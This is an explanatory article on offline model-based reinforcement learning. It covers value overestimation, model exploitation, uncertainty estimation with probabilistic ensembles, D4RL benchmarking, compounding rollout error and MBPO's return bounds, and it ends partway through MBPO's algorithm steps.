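# Uncertainty-aware dynamics models and pessimism in offline model-based reinforcement learning

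## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset and a learned model

Offline model-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, from a fixed record of past behaviour. A neural network first learns from the record to predict what each action leads to. The agent then practises against those predictions instead of in the real environment, which avoids the risk of trying out a half-trained agent on a real robot or patient. However, some of the predictions are wrong, and an agent that practises for long enough tends to settle on behaviour that looks excellent only because of these errors. Researchers have two main defences, which are to estimate where the predictions are unreliable and to build in pessimism, which means valuing poorly supported behaviour below its estimated worth.

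### States, rewards and values

A simulated two-legged robot might have to learn to walk using a log of a million time steps from earlier attempts, most of them clumsy. At each step, the state s records the angles and speeds of the robot's joints, the action a sets the torques of its motors, and the reward r(s,a) increases with forward speed. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means finding a better policy.

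The standard formal description is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, the paper behind one of the field's best-known methods, write as

M = (S, A, T, r, μ₀, γ).

S and A are the sets of possible states and actions. The dynamics T(s′|s,a) give the probability of each next state s′, and μ₀ is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action alone, whatever the robot did before. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return of an attempt is the discounted sum

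r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and J(π, M) denotes the return that policy π earns on average in M. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of the same reward now, and a robot that earned 1 on every step forever would have a return of 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

To improve a policy it helps to know how good each action is. The value function Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

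Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[Q(s′,a′)],

where s′ comes from the dynamics and a′ from the policy: the value now is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the robot lands. Learning algorithms turn the equation into the Bellman update. They take a logged step (s, a, r, s′), compute the target r + γQ(s′,a′) from the current estimate of Q, and move Q(s,a) towards it.

Each estimate therefore depends on another, which is called bootstrapping. This is harmless when the dynamics are known exactly, because each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*). With a finite dataset, each round is a regression onto targets computed from the previous round's Q-function, and an error at s′ carries over into the estimate at s. Q-learning, which aims directly at the best policy, uses the highest Q(s′,a′) over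 all actions a′ in its target.

An actor-critic algorithm trains two networks together. The critic estimates Q by Bellman updates, and the actor, which is the policy, shifts towards actions with high Q estimates. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018, also gives the actor a bonus for randomness in its actions.

### Online and offline, with and without a model

In online learning, an agent acts, records what happens, updates its policy and acts again. In offline learning, it trains on a fixed log of data collected by one or more behaviour policies, whose workings may be unknown, and has no contact with the environment until training is over. The reasons for accepting this restriction are mostly practical. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that collecting data is expensive with robots and dangerous in driving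 or healthcare. Jiang and Xie stress that in clinical trials and online teaching, people are part of the environment, and nobody has an accurate simulator of their psychology or biology to train on.

A model-free method learns Q or the policy directly from the logged steps. A model-based method first fits a dynamics model, T̂, which predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and action. Replacing T with T̂ gives a learned MDP, M̂, in which the agent can generate rollouts (sequences of simulated steps), limited only by available compute.

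Yu and colleagues argue that a dynamics model is likely to generalise better than a Q-function because every logged step provides a training signal, even when rewards are rare, and because supervised training is more stable than bootstrapping. They first compared SAC with MBPO, an online method that trains its policy partly on a dynamics model's predictions. Neither algorithm was designed for offline data, but MBPO did substantially better on both offline tasks they tried. Two tasks are limited evidence, but the result motivated much of the work that followed.

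### Distribution shift

The log records what followed from the earlier policies' actions. A better policy must take different actions, so offline learning has to infer from the logged outcomes what other actions would have led to. *Understanding the World Through Action* (2021) describes this as answering counterfactual questions. Suppose the logged robot shuffles and the new policy takes longer strides. This changes the robot's lean and speed, and within a few steps it reaches states that the log barely contains, where both a Q-function and a dynamics model can only extrapolate.

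Distribution shift is the difference between the states and actions in the data and those the learned policy visits. Supervised learning usually assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Here the test distribution depends on the learned policy, so it shifts each time the policy changes.

One way to judge a new policy from the log alone is to give more weight to logged attempts that resemble what the policy would do. Jiang and Xie show why this fails on long tasks. In an environment with one state and two actions, where a coin flip chose every logged action, a policy that always takes the first action agrees with a logged sequence of H steps with probability 1/2^H. At 20 steps, only about one sequence in a million is useful, even though the log contains enough data to judge both actions. Q-functions and dynamics models avoid this problem because they learn from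 single steps and join them together, but they need coverage, meaning that the dataset must represent the states and actions the policy would visit.

A high-quality dataset can still have poor coverage. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) note in *D4RL* that running a leading off-policy algorithm (one that can learn from another policy's data) on an expert's trajectories can make the Q-values diverge. Expert data covers a narrow range of behavior and contains few mistakes, so it provides little information about their consequences.

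Like distribution shift, hidden confounders can make logged data misleading. These are unrecorded influences on both the logged action and its outcome. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), most of the literature leaves them out and treats offline learning purely as a distribution-shift problem. That simplification is fair for a simulated robot whose full state is in the log, but it may not be for hospital records.

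### From prediction error to model exploitation

Ordinary errors would matter less if they cancelled out. Maximisation prevents this, and a small case shows how. Suppose the robot is in a state with ten possible actions, all equally good, each with a true value of 100. The learner's estimates carry random errors of up to 1 in either direction. One set of estimates might be

99.3, 100.6, 99.9, 100.1, 99.2, 100.8, 100.4, 99.6, 99.7, 100.4.

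The average is exactly 100, and the error in each estimate is less than 1%. But a maximising policy picks the sixth action, so the learner estimates the state's value as 100.8.

If the errors of m actions are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, all of them fall below x with probability ((x + 1)/2)^m, and the largest error is on average (m − 1)/(m + 1). This bias is about 0.33 for two actions, 0.82 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives the same formula and also proves a lower bound that does not require independence. If the true values are equal and the errors average zero across the actions but are not all zero, the maximum estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the mean squared error. For the ten estimates listed, C is 0.272, so the maximum is too high by at least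 about 0.17.

Bootstrapping can make a small bias large. If a new bias of 0.82 entered at every state on every update, with γ = 0.99, the average inflation b would settle where b = γ(b + 0.82), which is about 81. A state worth 100 would then appear to be worth 181. Real errors are less regular than this, and their unevenness causes the damage, because bootstrapping then spreads wrong information about which states are better than others. Perfectly uniform inflation would do no harm, because it would leave the ranking of the actions unchanged.

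Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN, a version of Q-learning with a deep network, on Atari games and found that its value estimates were consistently higher than the returns its policies earned. In two games where the overestimation was extreme, scores dropped when it began. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to select the action and another to estimate its value, and it brought the estimates much closer to the true values. These experiments were online, however, and two networks that learn from the same fixed dataset are likely to be inaccurate in the same places, where the data is missing.

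Online learning also naturally corrects overestimates. The robot tries the sixth action, earns 100, and lowers its estimate. Some online algorithms deliberately favour uncertain actions because trying them is informative. In offline learning, the robot never tries the action during training, so the overestimate stays.

The same selection effect applies to whole policies when the agent trains in a learned model. The model's predicted return, J(π, M̂), equals the true return, J(π, M), plus some error. Searching for the policy with the highest predicted return therefore tends to select one whose error is positive. This search covers far more options than a choice among ten actions, since torques vary continuously and an attempt at walking involves a sequence of hundreds of them. The errors are also larger where data are sparse. Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrated this by fitting curves to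 a few exact values. A curve flexible enough to pass through every sampled point had larger errors between the points, and the maximum over several such curves was a larger overestimate.

Suppose the log has no example of the robot leaning forward by forty degrees at full speed. The learned model T̂ still returns a prediction. If it wrongly predicts that the robot will be upright and accelerating on the next step, policy optimisation pushes the policy towards leaning. This is model exploitation, where policy optimisation tends to find behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong. Yu and colleagues regard it as especially serious offline because no further data will correct the model.

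A natural defence is to have the model estimate how reliable each prediction is. The estimate must separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment, because only epistemic uncertainty indicates that the agent has moved outside the data's coverage.

### The D4RL benchmark

Most of the experimental evidence on these methods comes from D4RL, a collection of datasets and simulated tasks released by Fu and colleagues in 2020. It includes mazes, a robotic hand and simulated driving, but model-based papers most often use three walking and running robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner. D4RL has several datasets for each robot.

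| Dataset | Source of the data |
|---|---|
| random | A policy with random initial weights |
| medium | One million steps from a policy that SAC trained only part of the way |
| medium-replay | Everything in the training buffer up to the point where the policy reached the medium level |
| medium-expert | Equal amounts of expert and lower-quality data |

*Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning* (2021) points out that early papers call the medium-replay data "mixed". These data come from a training buffer filled by many successive policies, whereas the medium data come from a single policy, so the two datasets differ in coverage as well as in skill.

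Fu and colleagues put all results on a common scale, the normalized score:

100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score).

A random policy scores 0, and an expert policy, which for these robots is a SAC agent, scores 100. If the random policy earned 20 points and the expert 3,220, a policy that earned 1,620 would score 50. A policy that earns more than the expert scores above 100. The algorithms discount rewards, but the "score" in the formula is the undiscounted sum of rewards over an attempt, according to the Farama Foundation, which maintains the software.

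The robot datasets exist in versions v0, v1 and v2, and scores on v0 are not comparable with scores on v2. The foundation's release notes state that v2 corrected Hopper's performance and the fields for positions and velocities. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) kept to v0 as the harder test because its Hopper data contain low-return trajectories, while *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) uses v2. *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that Decision Transformer, a sequence-prediction method, was evaluated on v2 but compared with published v0 results for a rival method. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) attributes some of the conflicting figures in the literature to such version differences, and adds that most papers average over only three random seeds,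 which is often too few to separate methods.

In *Minari*, a newer collection of datasets, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) describe D4RL as still the default benchmark, although it depends on simulator software that is no longer maintained. Minari's MuJoCo datasets come from stronger experts, whose returns are 1.34 times those of D4RL's reference expert on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d. A score of 100 on these datasets therefore represents a higher return than a score of 100 on D4RL.

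Fu and colleagues list randomness in the environment among the real-world properties that D4RL does not explore in depth, so good scores on the benchmark provide little evidence that a method can tell a noisy environment from an unfamiliar one. D4RL also tests the final policy in the simulator itself, which a hospital with only its records could not do.

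## Probabilistic ensembles and the two kinds of uncertainty

Networks trained on the same dataset tend to make similar predictions for transitions that appear in it often and different predictions for transitions that it lacks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), an algorithm based on this tendency. PETS learns online, so new data can correct its model after every trial. Offline methods have since adopted the same kind of dynamics model, a probabilistic ensemble, but they cannot collect new data to correct it.

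### Training the networks and choosing actions

PETS starts with one trial of random actions. It then alternates between fitting a dynamics model to everything recorded so far and using the model to choose actions for another trial. Each network in the model takes the current state and action and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state, with a mean μ and a variance σ² for each component of the state. For one component, the training loss on a recorded step is

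(μ − s′)²/σ² + log σ².

Up to constants, this is the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the network gave a high probability to what happened. The first term grows with the error, but less steeply if the predicted variance is large. The second term penalizes large variances. If the mean is off by 0.2, a predicted variance of 0.04 gives a loss of about −2.2, while 0.01 gives −0.6 and 1 gives 0.04. The best variance for a given error is the squared error, so over many similar steps the network learns to output the average squared distance between its mean and the outcomes. When the mean is right, that average measures the environment's randomness, or aleatoric uncertainty.

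A single network of this kind does not measure how wrong its mean may be for lack of data. PETS therefore trains five networks, each on its own bootstrap sample of N steps drawn at random, with replacement, from the N recorded steps. Some steps appear several times in a sample, and about 37% do not appear at all. As an illustration, Chua and colleagues trained two bootstrapped networks on noisy points from a sine curve, with a gap in the middle. The networks' predictions agreed where there were points and diverged in the gap.

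To choose an action, PETS tries out candidate sequences of actions in the model. It makes 20 copies of the current state, known as particles, and moves each one forward a step at a time. At each step, one member of the ensemble predicts a Gaussian over the particle's next state, and PETS samples the next state from it. PETS scores each action sequence by its total reward, averaged over the particles.

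The cross-entropy method searches for a high-scoring action sequence. It draws several hundred sequences at random, keeps the best few, shifts the sampling distribution towards them and draws again. When Chua and colleagues tested the search on the true HalfCheetah simulator, five rounds of 500 sequences did significantly better than 2,500 sequences drawn all at once. PETS carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the resulting state, and plans again from there. This repeated replanning is called model predictive control.

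### Splitting the predicted variance

An ensemble's total uncertainty about the next state has two sources, and a short calculation separates them. Take one component of the state and an ensemble of B members, where member b predicts mean μ_b and variance σ_b². Picking a member at random and drawing from its Gaussian gives a next state s′ whose mean is μ̄, the average of the μ_b. The expected value of s′² under member b is σ_b² + μ_b², so the total variance is

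Var(s′) = (1/B) Σ (σ_b² + μ_b²) − μ̄²

= (1/B) Σ σ_b² + (1/B) Σ (μ_b − μ̄)².

The first term, the average of the members' predicted variances, estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second term, the variance of their predicted means (ensemble disagreement), estimates epistemic uncertainty. With unlimited data, the members should converge and the second term should vanish. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), which Chua and colleagues cite for the separation, derives such a split for Bayesian neural networks.

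Suppose five members predict the robot's forward speed after the next step, and every one of them outputs a variance of 0.04.

| | Members' means | Average variance | Variance of the means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the data | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.044 |
| Far from the data | 0, 2, −1, 3, 1 | 0.04 | 2 | 2.04 |

The ensemble's average prediction is 1.0 in both rows, so the average alone doesn't show that disagreement is 500 times larger in the second row.

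The total variance would have been enough to tell these two rows apart, because the noise is the same in both. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the general point that differences in total variance mainly reflect epistemic uncertainty when noise is constant across states, but also reflect differences in noise when it depends on the state. An exploring agent that relies on the total may then keep returning to a noisy spot where there is nothing left to learn. In offline learning, a pessimistic agent that relies on the total would instead avoid actions with variable outcomes, even when the log covers those outcomes thoroughly.

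### Keeping one member or switching at every step

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty for a single step requires only the members' outputs. Over a longer rollout, the separation also depends on which member moves each particle. Chua and colleagues describe two schemes for this. Under TS∞, each particle keeps the same member for the whole rollout. TS1 instead picks a member at random for each particle at every step.

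An ensemble might have two members that predict no noise, one predicting that the robot drifts 0.1 to the right on each step and the other that it drifts 0.1 to the left. After ten steps, TS∞ has put half of the particles at +1 and half at −1. Particles that share a member have identical positions, so the aleatoric variance is 0. The variance between the two groups' means is 1, all of it epistemic.

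TS1 gives every particle a random mixture of left and right steps. Most particles end up near 0, and the variance of their positions is only 0.1. Nearly every particle has passed through both members, so the particles can't be grouped by member and compared, and the result looks like a mildly noisy environment. Only about one particle in 500 ends at +1 or −1, the only endpoints possible under either member alone. The real physics stays the same from one step to the next, as do the dynamics each particle follows under TS∞.

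Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) report in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* that TS1 nevertheless became the usual choice. They show that, in a model of a one-dimensional random walk, TS1 rollouts spread much more widely than the real walk because epistemic uncertainty enters the predictions as if it were noise.

*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes an alternative, Infoprop, which first estimates the environment's own noise by merging the members' Gaussians into one, giving more weight to members with smaller variances. In the speed example, the merged variance is 0.04 in both rows. Infoprop then treats disagreement as interference on a communication channel and calculates how much variance remains in the environment's next state once a state sampled from the ensemble is known. The remaining variance is about 0.0036 near the data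 and about 0.039 far from it, where the sample carries almost no information. A rollout stops once the uncertainty at one step, or the total along the path, passes a threshold. The method depends on the members being right on average, which the paper assumes by treating the model's bias as negligible.

### Results, and what happens without each kind of uncertainty

Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching and pushing with a robot arm, and running with HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, it needed 8 times fewer samples than SAC and 125 times fewer than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another model-free algorithm. On all four tasks, it matched PPO's final performance in fewer than 100 trials. These results did much to change the general view among researchers at the time that model-based methods with neural networks learn quickly but end up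 with worse policies. The learning curves make every method look somewhat better than it was, because they plot the best reward seen so far and cannot show a later decline.

The ablations compared four dynamics models that represent both kinds of uncertainty, one kind or neither.

| Dynamics model | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of probabilistic networks | Yes | Yes | 1 |
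| One probabilistic network | Yes | No | 2 |
| Ensemble of deterministic networks | No | Yes | 3 |
| One deterministic network | No | No | 4 |

The full ensemble was best on every task except the pole on a cart. Removing the aleatoric part hurt more than removing the epistemic part, which is surprising because the simulated physics is deterministic. Perhaps the variance output also helps training, since the loss gives less weight to errors on steps that are hard for a network to fit. In a further test, Chua and colleagues added noise to the robot's actions, with a standard deviation of up to 20% of the permitted range. Probabilistic ensembles then performed better and more consistently than deterministic models.

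The PETS planner maximises the average reward over the particles and subtracts nothing for uncertainty, so these experiments do not show that PETS is cautious. If the five members predicted rewards of 0, 2, −1, 3 and 1 for one plan and exactly 1 each for another, the two plans would score the same. This is acceptable in PETS because trying the first plan produces data that resolves the disagreement. Offline methods such as MOPO cannot collect that data, so they have to add an explicit penalty for uncertainty.

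The papers also disagree about how much the handling of particles matters. Chua and colleagues compared trajectory sampling with simpler schemes, including one that follows only the mean prediction, and found that the choice of model mattered more. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report large effects. Their PETS variant, DPETS, moves each particle to its ensemble member's mean prediction without a random draw, so only epistemic uncertainty accumulates along the rollout. When they put the aleatoric draws back, the average maximum return fell from 3,428 to 1,201 on Hopper and from 4,151 to 2,323 on Walker2d, while the pushing task hardly changed. On HalfCheetah it fell from 25,094 to 9,264, but the higher figure has a spread of ±14,872 over only three trials. Leaving out the draws suits a deterministic simulator, but in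 an environment with real randomness it would hide real risks from the planner.

### Where the estimates fail

The variance that each network predicts is unreliable outside the training data. Chua and colleagues explain that no term in the loss controls it there, and they saw it occasionally collapse to zero or grow towards infinity. Keeping it between the lowest and highest variances found on the training data helped significantly. These bounds prevent extreme values but cannot make the variance correct. If the log covers only dry ground, for example, the highest variance found on dry ground becomes the upper limit for predictions about ice. Away from the data, the first term of the split is therefore only a bounded guess, and disagreement between the networks has to provide the warning that a prediction is unreliable.

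Disagreement among five members gives a rough estimate of variance. If their means were independent draws from a Gaussian, the estimate's standard error would be about 71% of the true variance. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, also cautions that the number of members affects how stable the variance is.

Five networks are an even cruder substitute for a Bayesian posterior, which would weigh every possible dynamics function by its prior plausibility and its fit to the data. If 10% of the posterior's weight were on dynamics in which the robot falls, five independent draws would have a 59% chance of including none of them, and 100 draws would have a chance below 0.01%. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains 100 dynamics models and maintains a probability distribution over which of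 them are right. But networks trained separately on one log are not independent draws from a posterior. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which popularised ensembles of probabilistic networks for estimating uncertainty, presented them as a non-Bayesian method.

More members also do not help with errors that all of them share. If the true outcome is y, the members' average squared error is

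(1/B) Σ (μ_b − y)² = (μ̄ − y)² + (1/B) Σ (μ_b − μ̄)².

Disagreement is only the last term, and it can be close to zero while the term before it, the squared error of the average prediction, is large. The members have the same architecture and learn from the same log, which makes shared errors likely. Bootstrapping varies how often each recorded step appears, but it cannot add steps that are missing from the log. If the log has no steps in which the robot leans forward by forty degrees, neither do the five bootstrap samples. Disagreement at that angle depends on how differently the networks happen to extrapolate.

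Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, demonstrate the problem on a one-dimensional regression task. The true curve oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left of the input range, and is smooth but noisy on the right. The members of their ensemble all smoothed over the oscillations in much the same way. The ensemble therefore estimated high aleatoric uncertainty on the left, despite the low noise, and low epistemic uncertainty, although its predictions there were wrong.

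This result follows from the loss function. A network whose mean is consistently off by 0.2 in a noiseless region minimises its loss by predicting a variance of 0.04. The "near the data" row of the speed example could therefore come from an environment with no randomness, where all five members are wrong by about 0.2. A method that penalises only disagreement between members would treat that prediction as reliable.

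Jiménez and colleagues also tested how much of the variation in predictions an ensemble captures when bias is not the issue. They measured the variation due to both the data and the random seed by drawing 20 fresh datasets from the same source and training ten networks on each. An ordinary ensemble of ten networks, all trained on one dataset, understated the total because it captured only the variation due to the seed. Bootstrapping should recover some of the variation due to the data, but in their experiments it still fell short. They recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. For an offline agent, low disagreement is therefore a weaker reason to trust an action than high disagreement is to avoid one. Their examples are regression problems, so they don't establish how large the shortfall is in a dynamics model, which researchers have studied by measuring how closely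 disagreement tracks prediction error.

In some architectures, the ensemble members hardly disagree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) describes an "epistemic collapse", in which independently initialised graph networks converge to very similar functions. Their predictions stayed similar even when the inputs shifted and their errors grew, and the ensemble improved log-likelihood by less than 3% under this shift. The finding may not carry over to dynamics models for simulated robots, most of which are plain feed-forward networks, but it shows that separate initialisation does not guarantee diversity.

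### Alternatives to an ordinary ensemble

Despite these weaknesses, ensembles remain the standard. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that they have consistently beaten approximate Bayesian methods in independent benchmarks, including at detecting unfamiliar inputs, although the advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches ensemble disagreement as a practical response to model error. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) uses the same variance split in a new planner, but replaces the particles with a single Gaussian that has the ensemble's mean and total variance. Chua and colleagues had found that a similar simplification was competitive on low-dimensional tasks but unreliable on HalfCheetah.

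Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, come closest to behaving as an uncertainty estimate should away from the training data. Their variance there stays bounded and changes smoothly. On the cart-pole task, a Gaussian process method slightly outperformed PETS. However, its computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points, and Chua and colleagues could not run it on the three larger tasks. Going from a thousand steps to the million in a D4RL "medium" dataset would multiply the computing time by a billion. Standard Gaussian processes also assume smooth dynamics, which is a poor fit for the abrupt change when a foot hits the ground, and, according to Huang and colleagues, the same noise everywhere.

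Dropout needs much less computation than an ensemble because it uses only one network. It switches off a random subset of the network's units for each prediction and uses the spread over repeated predictions as the uncertainty estimate. The spread depends heavily on the dropout rate and the size of the network, both of which the designer chooses, so it is hard to interpret as a measure of missing data. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, Deep PILCO, a method based on dropout, failed on every benchmark task except balancing a pendulum. DPETS combines an ensemble with a restricted form of dropout that reuses a small fixed collection of subsets. On Hopper, DPETS achieved a return of 3,428 with this combination, compared with 2,395 when PETS's bootstrap ensemble replaced it and 1,968 when ordinary dropout did.

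The epinet is another way to avoid training several full networks. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as a small module, attached to an ordinary network, that takes an extra random input. A prediction that changes with that input indicates epistemic uncertainty.

A more direct response to shared errors is to train the members to differ. Kaur (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, tested five methods in PETS that add a repulsive force between members during training. All five beat the ordinary ensemble on the pushing task, and the best raised the average reward from −69.0 to −45.4. On HalfCheetah, only entropy-regularized gradient descent, one of the two methods Kaur proposes, beat the ordinary ensemble, averaging 6,185 against 5,394. The other four, including Kaur's second method,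 did worse. The HalfCheetah averages come from two runs each and vary by about 1,000 in either direction, so the improvement may be due to chance. Scores on the pole and cart task were nearly identical.

The mixed results fit Kaur's observation that making networks differ more from one another can make each of them less accurate. Kaur also warns that estimates of epistemic uncertainty can be misleading under distribution shift, because an ensemble's performance on unfamiliar inputs tends to correlate with its performance on familiar ones.

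## Compounding model error and short rollouts

An ensemble's disagreement describes a single predicted step, but a rollout chains many steps. After the first step, the dynamics model takes its own previous prediction as input, so errors build up. The usual remedy is to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu et al., 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), an online algorithm that uses short rollouts and that many offline methods later adapted.

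### How one-step errors grow

Suppose the model's prediction of the robot's lean is off by 0.1 degrees at every step. After each step, the total error consists of the new 0.1 degrees plus whatever the dynamics make of the error already in the input. If the dynamics multiply an existing error by L, the error e_t after t steps follows

e_{t+1} = L · e_t + 0.1.

When a robot is tipping over, small differences in its lean grow. With L = 1.1, the error is 1.6 degrees after ten steps and 116 degrees after 50, by which time the prediction is useless. With L = 1, the error after 50 steps is 5 degrees. If the robot tends to right itself, with L = 0.9, the error never exceeds 1 degree. The one-step error is the same in all three cases, so it is not enough to predict how long a rollout stays accurate.

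The error added at each step also grows, because the predicted states drift from the data and the model has to extrapolate. Janner and colleagues recorded a 450-step hopping sequence in the Hopper simulator, then replayed the same actions 1,000 times in the learned model. The joints traced a regular wave in the simulator, but in the model the wave gradually lost its shape and the predictions spread out. Replaying fixed actions is a harsh test, because a policy that reacts to the predicted state could correct some of the drift.

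### A bound on the true return

Janner and colleagues bounded how far the predicted return can exceed the true return. In their setting, a policy π_D collects data, a model learns from the data, and a new policy π trains in the model. The bound depends on two quantities, both measured in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event.

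The model error ε_m is the distance between the true and the predicted distribution over the next state and reward, averaged over the states that π_D visits at a given time step. If the average varies between time steps, ε_m is the largest one. The policy shift ε_π is the largest distance, in any state, between the action probabilities of π and π_D. With r_max for the largest possible reward, Theorem 4.1 states that

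J(π, M) ≥ J(π, M̂) − C, where

C = 2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π / (1 − γ).

If the new policy's predicted return exceeds the old policy's true return by more than C, the new policy is certain to be better.

The factor 1/(1 − γ)² comes from compounding. If two processes differ by at most δ at each step, their distributions over states differ by at most tδ after t steps, because each step passes on the existing difference and adds at most δ. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives

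Σ γᵗ · tδ = δγ / (1 − γ)².

An error of constant size would give only one factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. The second factor appears because the error at each of those steps has accumulated over many earlier steps. Doubling the effective horizon therefore roughly quadruples the correction. The policy shift enters twice because the proof first compares π with π_D in the real environment, then compares π_D in the real environment with π in the model.

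With γ = 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and both errors equal to 0.01, the first part of C is 594 and the second is 4, for a total of 598. No return can exceed 100, so even a policy with a perfect predicted return is guaranteed only a true return of at least −498, which every policy achieves. For C to be below 100, both errors would have to be under about 0.0017.

The bound is loose partly because it adds up the error step by step. With δ = 0.02, tδ exceeds 1 after 50 steps, although total variation distance can never exceed 1. The simulators used as benchmarks are also deterministic, so the true next state is a single point. A Gaussian prediction assigns that point zero probability, which makes the total variation distance 1 however accurate the predicted mean is. The theorem is more useful for understanding how errors accumulate than for calculating a bound on HalfCheetah.

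### Branched rollouts

Some earlier methods started every rollout from the beginning of the task, so the model had to predict the whole attempt. Papers often tested these methods on shortened versions of the benchmarks. A branched rollout instead starts from a real state in the dataset and runs for k steps under the current policy. Even if a robot has to walk for 1,000 steps, the model predicts only a few of them at a time. Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 used the special case k = 1, and researchers call methods that train a policy on a mixture of real and model-generated steps "Dyna-style".

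The disadvantage is that the starting states come from older policies. Theorem 4.2 compares the true return with J_branch, the return of a hybrid process that follows π_D in the real environment up to the branching point and then π in the model for k steps:

J(π, M) ≥ J_branch − 2 r_max [ γ^(k+1) ε_π / (1 − γ)² + (γ^k + 2) ε_π / (1 − γ) + k (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ) ].

The terms with γ^k are the cost of reaching the starting state under the old policy, and they shrink as k grows. The last term is the cost of relying on the model, and it grows with k. A best horizon between the two extremes seems possible, but a short calculation rules it out. The terms with γ^k add up to γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ)². One more step reduces this by γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ) and increases the last term by (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ). The extra step therefore pays only if

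γ^k ε_π > ε_m + 2ε_π,

which is impossible because γ^k is at most 1. The best horizon is k = 0, so the theorem, taken literally, recommends not using the model at all.

Janner and colleagues attribute this result to the 2ε_π in the last term, a worst-case allowance for how much less accurate the model becomes when the policy changes. To see how much accuracy the model actually loses, they trained models on data from one policy, continued to optimise the policy, and measured each model's loss on the new policies without retraining it. The loss rose as the policy moved away from the one that collected the data, but more slowly for models trained on more data.

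Theorem 4.3 replaces the allowance with ε_m′, the model error on the states that the current policy visits:

J(π, M) ≥ J_branch − 2 r_max [ γ^(k+1) ε_π / (1 − γ)² + γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ) + k ε_m′ / (1 − γ) ].

(The main text of the paper defines ε_m′ with the data-collecting policy's states, but the proof in the appendix uses the current policy's.) The same calculation as before now shows that one more step pays as long as

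γ^k ε_π > ε_m′.

With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.01, the best horizon depends strongly on the model error.

| Model error ε_m′ | Best horizon k |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 230 |
| 0.005 | 69 |
| 0.009 | 11 |
| 0.01 or more | 0 |

These horizons follow from the theorem but do not appear in the paper, whose main results come from rollouts of 1 to 25 steps. The guarantee is vacuous even at the best horizon. For ε_m′ = 0.005, the correction falls from 200 at k = 0 to about 169 at k = 69, still above the maximum return of 100.

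One likely reason much shorter rollouts work in practice is that the bound overestimates the harm of starting from states that older policies visited. SAC, the algorithm that trains MBPO's policy, can learn from those states, so moving the state distribution towards the current policy helps it less than the theorem implies.

The condition is also hard to apply in offline learning. An online agent can measure ε_m′ by running its current policy, but an offline agent cannot, because it has no data from that policy. Because the data-collecting policy stays fixed, ε_π grows as the learned policy improves. For a given model error, a larger ε_π favours longer rollouts, but it also means the policy is further from the data, where the model error is probably larger.

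### The MBPO algorithm and its results

MBPO trains seven probabilistic networks on bootstrap samples of all the real steps so far. Each network predicts the next state and the reward. The agent then takes 1,000 steps in the real environment, and after each one the algorithm

1. draws 400 real states at random from the stored data,
2. runs a rollout of k steps from each of them under the current policy, with a randomly chosen network predicting each step,
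3. stores the predicted steps in a separate dataset, and
4. updates the policy with SAC, mostly on predicted steps, 20 to 40 times.

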